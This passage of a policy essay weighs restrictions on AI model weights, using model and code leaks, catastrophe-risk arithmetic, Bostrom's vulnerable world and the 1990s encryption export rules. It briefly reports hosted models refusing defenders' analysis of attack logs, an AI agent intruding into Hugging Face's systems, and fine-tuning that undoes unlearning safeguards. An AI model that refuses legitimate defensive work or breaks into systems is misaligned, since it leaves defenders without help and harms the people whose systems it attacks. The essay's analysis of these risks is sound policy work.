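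These requests made LLaMA harder to find on two popular sites, but they could not remove the copies people already had. Nobody knows how much they reduced its use. There was also little time to observe their effect, because in July 2023 Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, and the leaked one no longer mattered much.

### Civitai, 2025

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Many of these models were small add-ons that let a general image model depict one person, and people used some of them to make pornography of real women without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

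The Darknet paper's argument fits small files like these, and users had time to save them before they disappeared. 404 Media's count shows that the ban failed to eliminate the models, but not whether it reduced the abuse, because the count didn't cover how many people used them. A model can survive on a second site and still lose most of its audience, particularly if casual users don't know where to look.

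### Claude Code, 2026

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A debugging file in a routine update pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the archive held nearly 2,000 files and that copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error. An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Ball's *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (2026) explains that the 2026 leak exposed the "harness", the software that connects a model to the user, tools and sources of data. The leak did not include any model's weights.

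After Anthropic complained to GitHub about one repository and nearly 100 named forks, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. GitHub's reason, quoted by Ars Technica, was that the complaint alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub had given the same reason in the LLaMA case three years earlier. Under GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), the site disables forks only if a complaint explicitly includes them, but one general sentence in the complaint was apparently enough to include thousands.

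Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had made public. A developer known as Theo lost a fork that, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), contained none of the leaked code, only a small edit of his own. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to the original repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, allowing GitHub to restore the others.

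This is a real example of enforcement going far beyond its target without any new law. It was a mild case because the people affected complained publicly and Anthropic narrowed its request almost at once. Large networks make such errors more damaging. In 2025, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice, according to GitHub figures cited in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026).

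The takedowns also missed the most popular version. Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. O'Reilly reports that 100,000 GitHub users starred (bookmarked) the rewrite in a single day. Ball explains that copyright covers code only as written, so a program that does the same thing with different code can avoid infringement. Jenkins is less sure that this one does, but it was still online a month later. Distillation creates a similar problem for rules about weights, because it can reproduce much of what a forbidden model does in a new model that a search for copies of the original won't find.

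### Whether takedowns still reduce use

Nobody can guarantee that every copy of a released model has been deleted. An inspector would have to know about every drive that had ever held the file, and copying could start again from a single drive they missed. This claim is as well supported as any in the debate, and people who favour restrictions also accept it.

Takedowns are often useful even though they leave existing copies in circulation. Napster lost its users although the songs remained on their computers. Casper and colleagues say that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of a model, but that withdrawing it can make it much less accessible. Most people use whatever is easiest to find, and a business is unlikely to build a product on a file from an anonymous torrent if it could be sued for doing so. For the largest models, a takedown that also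 reached cloud providers would cut off nearly everyone who lacks their own server.

How much removal helps depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Removing a face-swapping model from popular sites may prevent a good deal of abuse by bored teenagers, but it would do little against an intelligence agency, which could have saved the file on the first day. The evidence is also limited, because the available numbers for LLaMA, Civitai and Claude Code mostly count files and repositories. Researchers could instead compare how often people used a model before and after its removal.

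The first premise is partly true for open-weight models, because some copying and use will continue after a ban, whatever the government does. Whether the amount is substantial depends on the model's size, the quality of the legal alternatives and how determined people are to get it. Irreversibility can't be used to predict how many people will break the rules on hosted models, because those models have no public file to copy.

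### Acting before release

Many people conclude that limits must be enforced before a model is released. Toh and Jain argue this for the most capable models, which they would let vetted organisations use only through hosted services or similar arrangements. They would leave simple models for education freely downloadable.

A developer who delays publishing a model can still publish it later, but can't recall it once it is out. This is a good reason to wait when the dangers are uncertain and a short delay might reveal them. It is a weaker reason when another company is about to publish an equally capable model, because waiting then delays the benefits and prevents little harm. A government can also require a delay only if it has power over the developer. Irreversibility therefore makes early action more valuable, but doesn't establish that it will work or do more good than harm.

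Some early measures are modest. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the model. This only requires people outside the company to wait.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, because users can remove safeguards added later. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has reversed them. Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many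 harmless documents. In another test, filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering may never work well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Security is the earliest safeguard, since a developer can guard the weights from the first day of training. Like other industries that keep valuable secrets, an AI company can store the weights on as few machines as possible, restrict who may copy them and require a second person to approve each copy. Because the weights are a large file and the text a hosted model sends out takes up little space, the provider can also cap the traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need 56 days to extract six terabytes, which gives the company time to notice.

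Leading developers already treat security as part of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened security for new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The safety policies of all three call for stronger security once a model passes certain capability thresholds.

Better security on Meta's own servers would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers. Every additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. The Darknet paper describes a partial remedy called fingerprinting, in which the owner hides a different mark in each recipient's copy to identify who leaked a file. It cautions that recipients can obscure the marks by combining several copies. If fingerprinting worked for weights, a company could share a model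 with a few hundred researchers and have some hope of holding a leaker responsible.

Companies can also leak their own files by accident. Anthropic accidentally published the Claude Code source in an update that anyone could download, and it had made a similar mistake the year before. A company could conceivably release its model weights the same way, although a file of several terabytes is harder to include in an update by accident.

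A legal duty to guard weights would fall on the few companies that train leading models, and it would not require control over anyone else's computer. Unlike a ban on publishing, it also serves the interests of any company that sells access to its models. But it would do nothing about the models that developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu give away.

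## How much evasion a rule can tolerate

Whether a ban is worth having despite the evasion that remains depends largely on whether the harm takes many users or only one.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one person

Piracy and abusive images cause harm through many users who each do a limited amount, so a ban that stops 95% of users prevents about 95% of the harm, if those who continue do no more harm on average than those who stop. If the most active 5% made half the images and ignored the ban, the ban would prevent only the other half, but that would still spare many victims.

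A single person could start a pandemic or, perhaps, black out a region by hacking its power grid. Suppose that N people hold a model that makes such a disaster possible, and that each independently has a probability p of causing one. Each holder has a probability 1 − p of not causing one, so the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

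| Holders (N) | Chance that each causes a disaster (p) | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

A ban that stops 95% of a million holders leaves 50,000. The expected number of disasters falls by 95%, from ten to 0.5, just as piracy would, but the chance of at least one falls only from near certainty to 39%. Which figure matters more depends on the disaster. A country can survive ten regional blackouts but would much rather have one or none, so the ban would be a clear success. If the first disaster kills a large part of humanity, preventing later ones does little good, so the chance of at least one matters more. Reducing that chance to 1% would require stopping 99.9% of holders.

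The last row allows for the likelihood that a ban mostly deters harmless people, a common complaint about gun bans. If the remaining holders are ten times as dangerous as the average original holder, they pose half the original danger, and a disaster is again almost certain.

John Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, uses the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can destroy it. He treats p as a yearly probability, so the time in years until the cumulative risk reaches 50% is roughly 0.7 divided by N × p. If the table's first three rows described yearly risks, that time would be less than four weeks for a million holders, 17 months for 50,000 and 70 years for 1,000.

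The formula treats holders as independent, although one attack might inspire others or provoke a crackdown. Sotos also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Nobody has measured p for any AI model, so a government can't use the formula to work out how dangerous a release would be. The formula does show why "most people will comply" is a good defence of only some rules.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

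In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of the harm a single user can do. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would work out the secret or leak it, and people would hide some of the materials. He thinks hundreds of individuals would eventually each destroy a city, out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

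His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens policing and global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

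The argument for surveillance rests on ruling out the alternatives. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, so deterrence would fail. Restricting the materials would also fail if they are everywhere, and censorship cannot stop people from rediscovering the idea. That leaves catching people while they prepare, which requires watching everyone because nobody knows in advance who they are. Every country would have to do this, since people in a single unwatched country could cause the destruction. The system might also have to exist before the danger appears, because there could be only hours of warning.

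In his example, everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom also explains why halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed falls in the narrow range between the reduced total and the original one. By the same reasoning, a ban that removed 95% of dangerous holders would reduce the risk by roughly 20% to 45%, which is well worth having, but most of the risk would remain.

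He limits the argument in ways that matter for AI rules. For harms that build up from many small contributions, such as carbon emissions, he says it is tolerable for a few offenders to escape. He calls the case for surveillance one consideration among several and says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, which he considers well known. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else.

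### Objections to the inference

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups. He had seen no data series showing that such groups can do more damage than before, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad law, since equally extreme scenarios could be used to argue for less government power. The lack of a trend up to 2018 is weaker evidence now that GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox, though such attacks fall very far short of killing 15% of humanity.

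Surveillance could also produce more of the people it is meant to catch. Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. By the formula, surveillance that stopped nine in ten attempts would not reduce the number that succeed if it made attempts ten times as common. The paper's main illustration is a character in a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

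Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Good enough vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and a state that can watch everyone may use the power for itself. One reader replied that Bostrom is discussing technologies that devastate civilisation by default, so his argument already assumes that protective equipment fails. That reply works, but the dispute then becomes whether any such technology exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this question underlies many arguments about catastrophic risk. He adds that the answer depends partly on the state of the world, since whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity.

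The comparison between AI models and easy nukes is weakest here. A downloaded model might explain how to make a virus, but the user would still need DNA, equipment and skill. Hacking is closer to an easy nuke because a computer is often all the equipment an attacker needs, though a single cyberattack would be unlikely to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. His conclusion that universal surveillance is needed follows only if no other barrier remains.

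### What delay can buy

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, shows how much another barrier can matter. Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published instructions for assembling a virus, but they lacked a credible example of one that would cause a new pandemic. He argued that if every DNA supplier screened its orders, unauthorised access to dangerous DNA could fall more than a hundredfold.

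If screening by DNA suppliers also made each holder in the table a hundred times less likely to succeed, the chance of a disaster with a million holders and no ban would fall from nearly 100% to about 10%. The 95% ban alone would leave it at 39%, while the ban and screening together would bring it to about 0.5%. A rule about models can therefore tolerate much more evasion if DNA suppliers screen, and screening requires no control over anyone's computer.

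Like Toner, Esvelt would use a delay to build defences. He wants governments to set up genetic monitoring for new outbreaks, give essential workers reliable respirators and install germ-killing lights in buildings. A rule might keep a dangerous model to 1,000 holders for two years, after which a million people have it. If p, each holder's yearly chance of causing a disaster, is 1 in 100,000, the risk over those two years is about 2%. Without defences, a disaster in the third year is almost certain. Defences that cut p a thousandfold would lower the risk to about 1% a year.

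Discovering a defence isn't enough, because protection has to work nearly everywhere, while an attacker may need to act only once, in one place. Delaying a model's spread helps only if defenders use the time, and the restriction can also deny them access to the model.

### When withholding disarms defenders

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this problem mathematically. It compares four policies for a company that already has a dangerous AI model: keeping it under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it at once with its safeguards, and publishing it with almost none.

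The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal the model, imitate it or find a foreign substitute. Ordinary defenders can also find substitutes, though perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. If a model is published, sophisticated adversaries can remove its safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers.

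Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. If the average wait is 1/λ years, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and publication gives something new only to those people. His illustrative average waits are 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. After a year of withholding, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding would hold back a larger share of defenders than of the adversaries it was aimed at. Nearly all the opportunists would also lack one, which is the best argument for withholding in this model.

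In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an equally good model, so withholding a model deprives that state of nothing and leaves defenders worse equipped. Commey concludes that withholding is justified only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. Providers could also address the problem without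 publishing weights, by approving emergency responders in advance or giving them a private copy of the model.

Giving defenders a head start avoids some of the difficulty if they are quick. In Commey's model, defenders put protection in place at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years. The chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before publication is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). If defenders need five months on average and adversaries just over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

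With the illustrative values, a head start of about 20 months followed by publication does best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Widening the ranges raised controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%. The user must also supply a value for how much harm an irreversible catastrophe would do, so the model is more informative about ordinary hacking than about pandemics. Its most useful lesson is that a government defending a delay should be able to say whom it is delaying and for how long.

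### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to smugglers, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can monitor them. If so, a ban could reduce the number of users but make the dangerous ones harder to find.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best, and none of it compares use before and after a restriction. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. The case shows that people evade chip controls, but it provides little evidence about models. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden public AI tools. Those employees hide their use from their employer, but the companies that run the tools can still see what they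 type. Gomes also points to programs that run compressed models on home computers, but these spread while the models were legal.

Whether a restriction makes users harder to monitor probably depends on the restriction. If a hosted service turns a customer away, that person may download an open-weight model instead, and the provider can no longer monitor them. A ban on publishing weights could move casual users to hosted models, where providers can monitor them, because those would be easier to use than an illegal download. The ban would do little to hide the remaining users, since nobody was monitoring their private copies before it.

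Gomes thinks that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people's AI use visible, but prefers to let model weights circulate and build checks into chips. The chips would record training runs and limit any work they could not verify. Gomes worries about home computers, which this scheme would cover only if they contained such chips. This alternative to restricting models could therefore lead to the device controls that critics of restriction fear.

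## Control over code: encryption export rules and model weights as speech

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to send strong encryption software out of the United States needed a licence. Inside the country, Americans could write, sell and use any encryption. The rule resembled a ban on publishing weights, since it forbade one specific act and applied to files that cost almost nothing to copy. People evaded it, and officials and members of Congress proposed domestic controls on encryption, much as the argument's fourth premise predicts. But Congress never passed those controls, and the government eventually gave up most of the export rule.

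### The export rule and the 40-bit key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, nobody could export the weapons named on the US Munitions List without a licence from the State Department. The list included most software capable of keeping data secret, along with tanks and missiles. The State Department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so preferred foreigners to use encryption it could break. Exporting without a licence could lead to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

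In 1992 the government agreed with software companies to approve mass-market programs quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 machines that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Trying every key would have taken 11 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same machines 82 years, and trying every 128-bit key would have taken trillions of times the age of the universe.

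A 40-bit key protected a message from a nosy colleague, but a student with access to a computer lab could break it, and the NSA could do so more easily. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

The limit also became outdated as computers got faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Customers needed longer keys to stay as safe as before, so more ordinary products exceeded the limit. Thresholds based on training compute become outdated in the same way.

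### Why a book could leave the country and a disk could not

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and let friends post it on American computer networks. Copies soon spread abroad. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and federal prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed the copies they already had.

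The rule treated the same text differently depending on whether it was printed in a book or stored on a disk. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. (Source code is the text that programmers write and read. Another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.) The department told Karn he could export the book freely, but later told him that a disk holding the same source code was a munition.

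Officials had two reasons for treating books and disks differently. They treated a published book as public information, and licensing books would have invited a constitutional challenge that the government would probably have lost. They also argued that a disk was nearly ready to run, while someone would have to type in the code from a book. Scanners undermined the second reason. In 1997 the company Zimmermann founded exported the source code of a new version of PGP as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program legally.

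The government anticipated that people would evade export controls on electronic source code by printing it. When it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules in December 1996, it exempted printed source code but reserved the option to control print that a machine could scan. This is a small example of the slippery slope. People evade a rule about disks by using paper, so officials consider a rule about paper, though in this case they never imposed one.

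The export rule failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who went looking for it, but for several years it kept such encryption out of the programs that most foreigners used by default. Microsoft, Netscape and other large companies mostly obeyed, because they had export revenue to lose and executives who could go to prison. PGP was free and so had no sales to protect, but it was rather awkward to use.

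### Clipper, key escrow and the House bill

The first proposal to control encryption within the United States came in April 1993. The Clipper chip, designed by the NSA for telephones, would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key while allowing the police to decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. With legal authorisation, the police could obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the call's key and listen. Storing copies of keys so that the government can obtain them is called key escrow.

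Clipper was voluntary, and the government hoped to make it standard by buying large numbers of Clipper phones. Officials privately doubted that this would be enough. According to a February 1993 briefing paper, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had concluded that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this would require legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center later obtained the paper under freedom of information law. It shows that the agencies had accepted the argument's third premise, that no narrow remedy would do, before the public had heard of the chip.

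Clipper failed without any such law. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace the block of data meant for the police with a fake. The only check on the block was 16 bits long, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed, typically after about 65,000 attempts. The caller then had strong encryption that the police could not unlock. Few people outside the government bought the phones, since criminals and foreigners had good reason to choose something else.

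The government next used the export rule to push companies toward "key recovery", a version of escrow in which private firms could hold the keys. Under the regulations of December 1996, a company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop key recovery. Software sold only in the United States didn't need it, but a company that wanted a single product for the world market would have had to offer Americans the version that gave the police access.

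Congress came closest to requiring police access to domestically encrypted text in 1997. Bob Goodlatte, a Republican from Virginia, had introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to relax the export rules and bar the government from requiring key escrow. In September the House Intelligence Committee rewrote it to require encryption products sold in the United States after January 2000 to give the police immediate access to readable text when a court ordered it. Michael Oxley, a former FBI agent, and Thomas Manton offered a similar amendment in the Commerce Committee, which rejected it by 35 votes to 16. Several committees had approved conflicting versions of the bill, and the full House never voted on any of them.

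The fear of escalation was therefore reasonable at the time. The FBI's director supported domestic controls, and one committee had approved legislative text for them. But the export rule was only part of the cause of the push for domestic controls. The NSA wanted to read foreign messages, while the FBI mainly wanted to keep its wiretaps working in America and would have worried about encrypted phones even if exports had never been restricted. Volokh's mechanism, in which people see a law broken openly and vote to enforce it more strictly, explains the proposal to control printed code better than it explains Clipper.

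### What stopped the escalation

In September 1999 the Clinton administration said it would drop most of the export limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after telling the government where it would be posted. Controls remained on some sales to foreign governments and on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence, a narrower remedy than a mandate covering everybody's software.

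Foreign competition was probably the main reason for this. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. An American export ban could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who could buy it from an Irish or German company, and it cost American firms sales. The software industry was an unusually effective opponent because it was rich, growing and almost united on the question.

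The courts added pressure, but the timing makes them a weaker explanation for the rule change than is commonly claimed. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that Daniel Bernstein was a mathematics student at Berkeley when the State Department refused to let him publish an encryption program called Snuffle and his paper about it. He sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in his favour, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding law.

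The other famous decision came in April 2000, three months after the new rules, so it could not have caused the change. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In his case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security could outweigh that protection.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 revived the idea of domestic controls on encryption. Within days, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law guaranteeing the government access to encrypted messages. He dropped the idea about a month later, and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed that October, contained no such requirement. This counts against Scott Alexander's prediction that governments will ban open-weight models in a panic after the first disaster. It is only one case, though, and by 2001 online banking and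 shopping already depended on strong encryption.

After its open attempt to control everyone's encryption failed, the government secretly tried to weaken some of it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products and make their encryption easier to break. Anyone who cites the 1990s as proof that escalation stops has to account for this programme. Unlike a device mandate, however, it left people free to write and use whatever encryption they wanted.

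### What the export rule achieved

The export rule gave the NSA several years in which many foreigners used encryption it could break. No public record shows how much useful intelligence came from this. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, judged that the controls could delay the spread of strong encryption but not stop it. The committee recommended relaxing them gradually and opposed any ban on using encryption in the United States.

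It also found that the controls had made strong encryption less available to Americans, although the rule supposedly didn't restrict them. Some companies sold the weaker version of their software everywhere to avoid producing two. In 2015, long after the rule had ended, researchers found that many web servers still supported the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. Breaking one of the keys cost about $100 in rented computing. A narrow rule had made people's computers less secure without giving the government any new power over them, a harm that the five premises leave out.

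The rule worked better as a delaying measure. The government kept it several years too long but did relax it.

The forces that stopped escalation over encryption may also stop it over AI. Foreign competition is at least as strong, since the best open-weight models are already Chinese. In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, reviewed whether to restrict weights. Its report, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warns that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other capable countries don't impose similar limits. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), a 2018 export statute requires U.S. officials to consider a technology's development abroad, how a control would affect its development at home, and whether the control would limit its spread. She reports that the few existing controls on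 AI software are narrow and cover only closed-weight models.

Industry is less certain to oppose controls than it was in the 1990s, when almost every software company lost money from the export rule. A ban on publishing weights would hurt companies that build on open models but help those that sell access to hosted ones, including some of the richest firms in the field. Voters may also be more willing to accept intrusive controls, because a model could help carry out an attack, whereas strong encryption mostly hid crimes committed by other means.

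### Whether weights are speech

American courts could also stop a ban on publishing model weights at the start. Much depends on whether publishing weights counts as speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. If it doesn't count, a licence to publish weights is legally much like a licence to sell medicine.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights are generally not speech. He reads the Bernstein opinion as saying that code can be speech, but not that all code is. The judges protected source code because people read it to learn from one another, and they expressly declined to rule on object code. Weights mainly instruct a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot understand them by reading them, as a programmer can with source code.

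He borrows a joke from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the Junger decision for protecting code on the grounds that it conveys information about itself. By that reasoning, Kerr wrote, a padlock is speech because taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works, and so is robbing a bank, because it is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. The First Amendment would then cover everything, since everything conveys information about itself.

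The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for the NTIA review, accepts the comparison between weights and object code but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that weights communicate information to a computer and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so. This argument would protect too much, for the reason Kerr gave: a garage door opener also communicates information to a machine.

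A better argument is that weights are scientific data. Researchers publish them so that others can check results, and some study them directly to learn how a model works. Rozenshtein replies that seismograph data describes the world, while people mainly use weights to run a model. That is how most downloads are used, but not all. A court might well protect the weights of a small research model that scientists share for study, but not those of a product with millions of users, even though the two files look alike.

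Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use hosted models. But that reply is weaker if the government also restricts who may use hosted models, so two narrow rules together could be harder to defend in court than either alone. He also accepts that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. In that case, the government would have to show that its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing the message, and that the limit restricted no more speech than necessary.

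Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to restrict their distribution. In a case about code for decrypting DVDs, a federal appeals court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the code did. A ban on publishing weights that help people break into networks could be defended on the same ground. A ban on models that express certain political opinions would almost certainly fail, because it would target content. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that most current proposals have the same defect, but its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model tells people rather than who may have the weights.

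### Whether a licence would be a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops people from publishing, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. The Bernstein panel objected to the encryption licence on this ground because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm final deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. These objections were to how the licence worked, so a better-designed one might have survived.

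In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. He thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, and that this risk outweighed the usual rule against blocking publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information. A court might block a model's release on equally grave evidence that it could help make a biological weapon, but it would find the order hard to justify once an equally capable foreign model was available for download.

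Legal scholars disagree about how a licensing requirement for model weights would fare in court. Mark and Scher (2025) set out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI in *Governing AI R&D*, and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. They think the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. Even so, they class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) likewise warned NTIA that the government might have to tailor its rules to satisfy the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Cremean expects the government to do better under export law, because she expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions there.

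In an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. A censor must decide quickly. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case, and the court must rule promptly. Applied to weights, these rules would prevent an agency from blocking a model simply by not deciding on the application.

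Those safeguards fit films better than models. Watching a film takes two hours, while testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may take months, and the result is often disputed. Because a wrong approval can't be undone, an agency would want publication to wait until it had finished testing, however long that took. The judges objected to the same open-ended delay in the encryption licence. A reasonable compromise might be a deadline of a few months, which the agency could extend only by persuading a judge. The Supreme Court has also allowed looser procedures for permits unrelated to content, such as those for events in a public park, so the procedures required for models would depend largely on whether courts saw a model's dangerous abilities as content.

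Vagle's approach should appeal to people who want a narrow rule and fear what might follow from it, since it is the kind of legal barrier Volokh recommends. But a right to publish weights, or to have a judge review a refusal, would do little to settle whether the government may put monitoring into chips. Someone worried about inspection of home computers would need other protections, such as the constitutional limits on searches.

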